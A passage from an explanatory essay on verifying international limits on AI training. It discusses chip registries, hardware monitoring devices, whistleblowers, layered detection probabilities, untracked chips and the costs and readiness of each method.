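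Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the chips while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors would learn little more than whether the declaration had passed. This is the kind of arrangement needed to meet Coe and Vaynman's two requirements.

Hardware can also provide evidence. Chips could sign records of the programs they have run, and separate devices could sample the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method that requires no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together.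 Inspectors would mainly have to check the network equipment and make sure nobody changed it. The slow connections might also hamper permitted work with images and video.

Finally, people may reveal violations that technical checks miss. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum, and inspectors could interview staff regularly and in person. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for a paper on its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%.

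Even that may be too optimistic about a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet none of its senior staff defected until 1989. And as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a secret project.

### What is ready and what it would cost

The methods that need the most access are closest to ready. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, except for the last row, which gives an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

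| Method | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and visits to data centres | Under a year | Governments must admit inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under a year | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under two years | Permanent foreign presence |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to existing chips | One to two years to develop, about one more to make and fit | Both sides must trust the device |
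| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years | Current chips may not be secure enough |
| Chips that count their own operations | 18 months to four years to develop, four more to spread | Most older chips must first go out of use |

The years count from the start of a serious effort, so the methods in the later rows may be no closer now than when Scher and Thiergart wrote two years ago. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can also recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only when the operator is not trying to disguise it. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of chips that count their own operations.

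Nvidia and other companies sell chips with a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions would withstand attack by a hostile state. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken comparable security features made by leading companies.

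Inspectors would cost little compared with the industry they monitored, but new hardware could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped about four million data centre chips of all kinds in 2023. Devices that attach to existing chips would avoid most of this expense, though inspectors might need millions of them to measure accurately.

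Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware in 2025. The money came from private philanthropies. Even at the top of that range, the two-year total of about $14 million would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips. Because hardly anyone has funded the technology, the lack of a finished version is weak evidence that governments could not have one.

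### Several imperfect checks

No single method has to be reliable if several can catch the same violation. Suppose hardware records, power measurements and whistleblowers each have a 50% chance of revealing a secret training run, independently of the others. All three would miss it one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they would catch 87.5% of such violations.

The result is much worse if the methods tend to fail together. Suppose that in 30% of cases the government runs the project so secretly that none of the three can detect it, and that in the other 70% each has a 71% chance of detecting it. Each method still works about half the time, but all three now fail about 32% of the time instead of 12.5%. If they always failed together, all three would fail half the time, the same as one method alone.

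Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: features built into chips, two kinds of external device, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. In a tightly controlled state, the last three could easily fail together, because a government that can silence its engineers may also be good at coaching them for interviews and catching spies. The two kinds of external device would also fail together if they shared a design flaw. Adding a different kind of check therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. Different kinds of check also protect each other, since anyone who tampers with a monitoring device needs technicians, who may reveal the tampering.

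A cheat can also choose which rule to break. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work took place, that it was allowed, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres are missing from the list. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of the fourth, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would be only about 30% effective.

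### Hidden and uncounted chips

Critics point out that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and Anthropic conceded this when it set its conditions for a pause. A run leaves no crater or launch pad, and an operator can spread it across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for secret data centres is unreliable, so they would rather track the chips. Tracking works well for chips that leave a factory after inspectors arrive, but less well for the millions that left earlier.

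According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at Epoch AI have located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though the search concentrated on the largest sites. They traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. An unknown owner may have nothing to hide, and a government with legal powers could learn far more than a research institute. But if a tenth of the chips attributed to China went to a secret project, and they were as fast as the chips in the earlier example, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than a month.

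A cap at the Illinois threshold would therefore be very hard to verify today. If the cap were a hundred times higher, the same hidden chips would need about seven years to exceed it, giving inspectors much longer to find them. But a higher cap would also permit more powerful models, so negotiators would have to choose between a strict limit that inspectors could not check with confidence and a looser one that they could.

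Counting new chips would gradually make limits easier to check. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and inspectors tracked every new chip, the share without a known owner would fall from about 22% to 9% in one year. This matters if companies are still building larger models, because a secret project using old chips would fall further behind them. It matters much less in a complete pause, when the project would only have to surpass models that already exist.

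### Limits that get harder to check

Because training methods keep improving, a secret project becomes easier even without more chips. In the earlier example, a project using 100,000 chips 10% of the time needed nearly ten months. If the chips became 2.5 times as powerful, it would need about four months. If better methods also halved the computing required, it would need about two. That might be too little warning for inspectors to act on, even if ten months would be ample.

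In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this problem for a pause in frontier AI. In the model, cooperation can last if both countries gain at least as much from it as they would have to spend on monitoring to deter cheating. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that a pause needs either an end date or a limit on new chips.

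Gan also finds that a follower gains less from copying as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead would suggest.

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to become impossible as dangerous training required fewer chips, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary building. They think inspectors could still control the chips in known data centres and track new chips from the factory, although this would cost more with more sites. The eight proposed agreements they reviewed gave less attention to finding hidden chips than to supervising known sites.

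One response would be to restrict the research that makes training more efficient, as some draft treaties do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such restrictions and acknowledges that governments could misuse these checks. Research is also harder to detect than a data centre, because an idea can spread in a conversation. Inspectors would have to watch scientists much more closely than anyone now proposes to watch computers.

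Baker and colleagues think verification could keep the most advanced systems under oversight long enough for people to prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread. If a model could find flaws in the software of power stations, for example, a year's delay would give engineers time to repair them. They do not expect verification to keep an ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely. Preventing superintelligence for decades would require measures beyond inspections and chip counts.

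### Measuring what a model does

Fujimoto and Benz raise a different objection. Nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, such as the neutron readings that distinguished one Soviet missile from another. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model will do harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside models but have no method that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

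A cap on training avoids much of this difficulty because chips, electricity and time are physical. But it limits only the size of a training run, and two runs of the same size can produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A limit on what models can do, such as a ban on those that help to design biological weapons, would address the danger more directly but would be harder to check. Confidential computing might eventually let inspectors confirm that the model they tested is the one a company uses, but not whether the test was any good. Scher and Thiergart warn that current tests cannot reliably show how a model is inclined to behave, especially if its developer wants it to pass.

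Promises about how armies use AI are even harder to verify. If Washington and Beijing agreed that a human must take part in major military decisions, an inspector could not tell from a chip's records whether an officer had thought about an order or merely pressed a button. Such a promise may still be useful, but it would depend on each side's interest in keeping it.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI, often faster than diplomats can negotiate. That speed is a serious problem for any treaty with fixed technical definitions. Private ownership is a smaller problem, since both governments already regulate companies and could require them to admit inspectors.

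### Time, trust and what happens after a violation

Another common objection is that inspections depended on trust that the United States and the Soviet Union took decades to build. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that good monitoring can replace trust. How confident a state needs to be in its rival's restraint depends on how large the prize and the danger are, so even imperfect inspections may be enough.

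The objection is stronger if it is about experience. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, while governments have given large-scale AI intense attention only since 2023. Each side would need time to examine the other's devices for hidden flaws and to learn which odd readings were harmless. Ansari thinks monitoring hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, which is to make tampering evident, because nobody can make tampering impossible.

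Time may also be short. Ansari warns that chip-making will not stay this concentrated, and that the concentration could end at about the time the most useful verification hardware comes into wide use. If China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign machines, inspectors will have more factories to watch and Washington will have less to offer in return for access. Governments could begin with the registry and the visits, which need no new technology, and add devices as engineers finish them. Even a trial at one data centre in each country would show whether inspectors could count chips without learning secrets.

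Detecting a violation is also useless without a response. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something suspicious first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then demand that the operator temporarily shut down the chips involved. If a violation proves serious, the other side could resume its own work, restrict exports or impose sanctions. The United States waited six years for the Soviet Union to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. A dispute that long over a training run would outlast a US lead of seven or eight months, so an agreement would have to set deadlines in advance for each step of the response.
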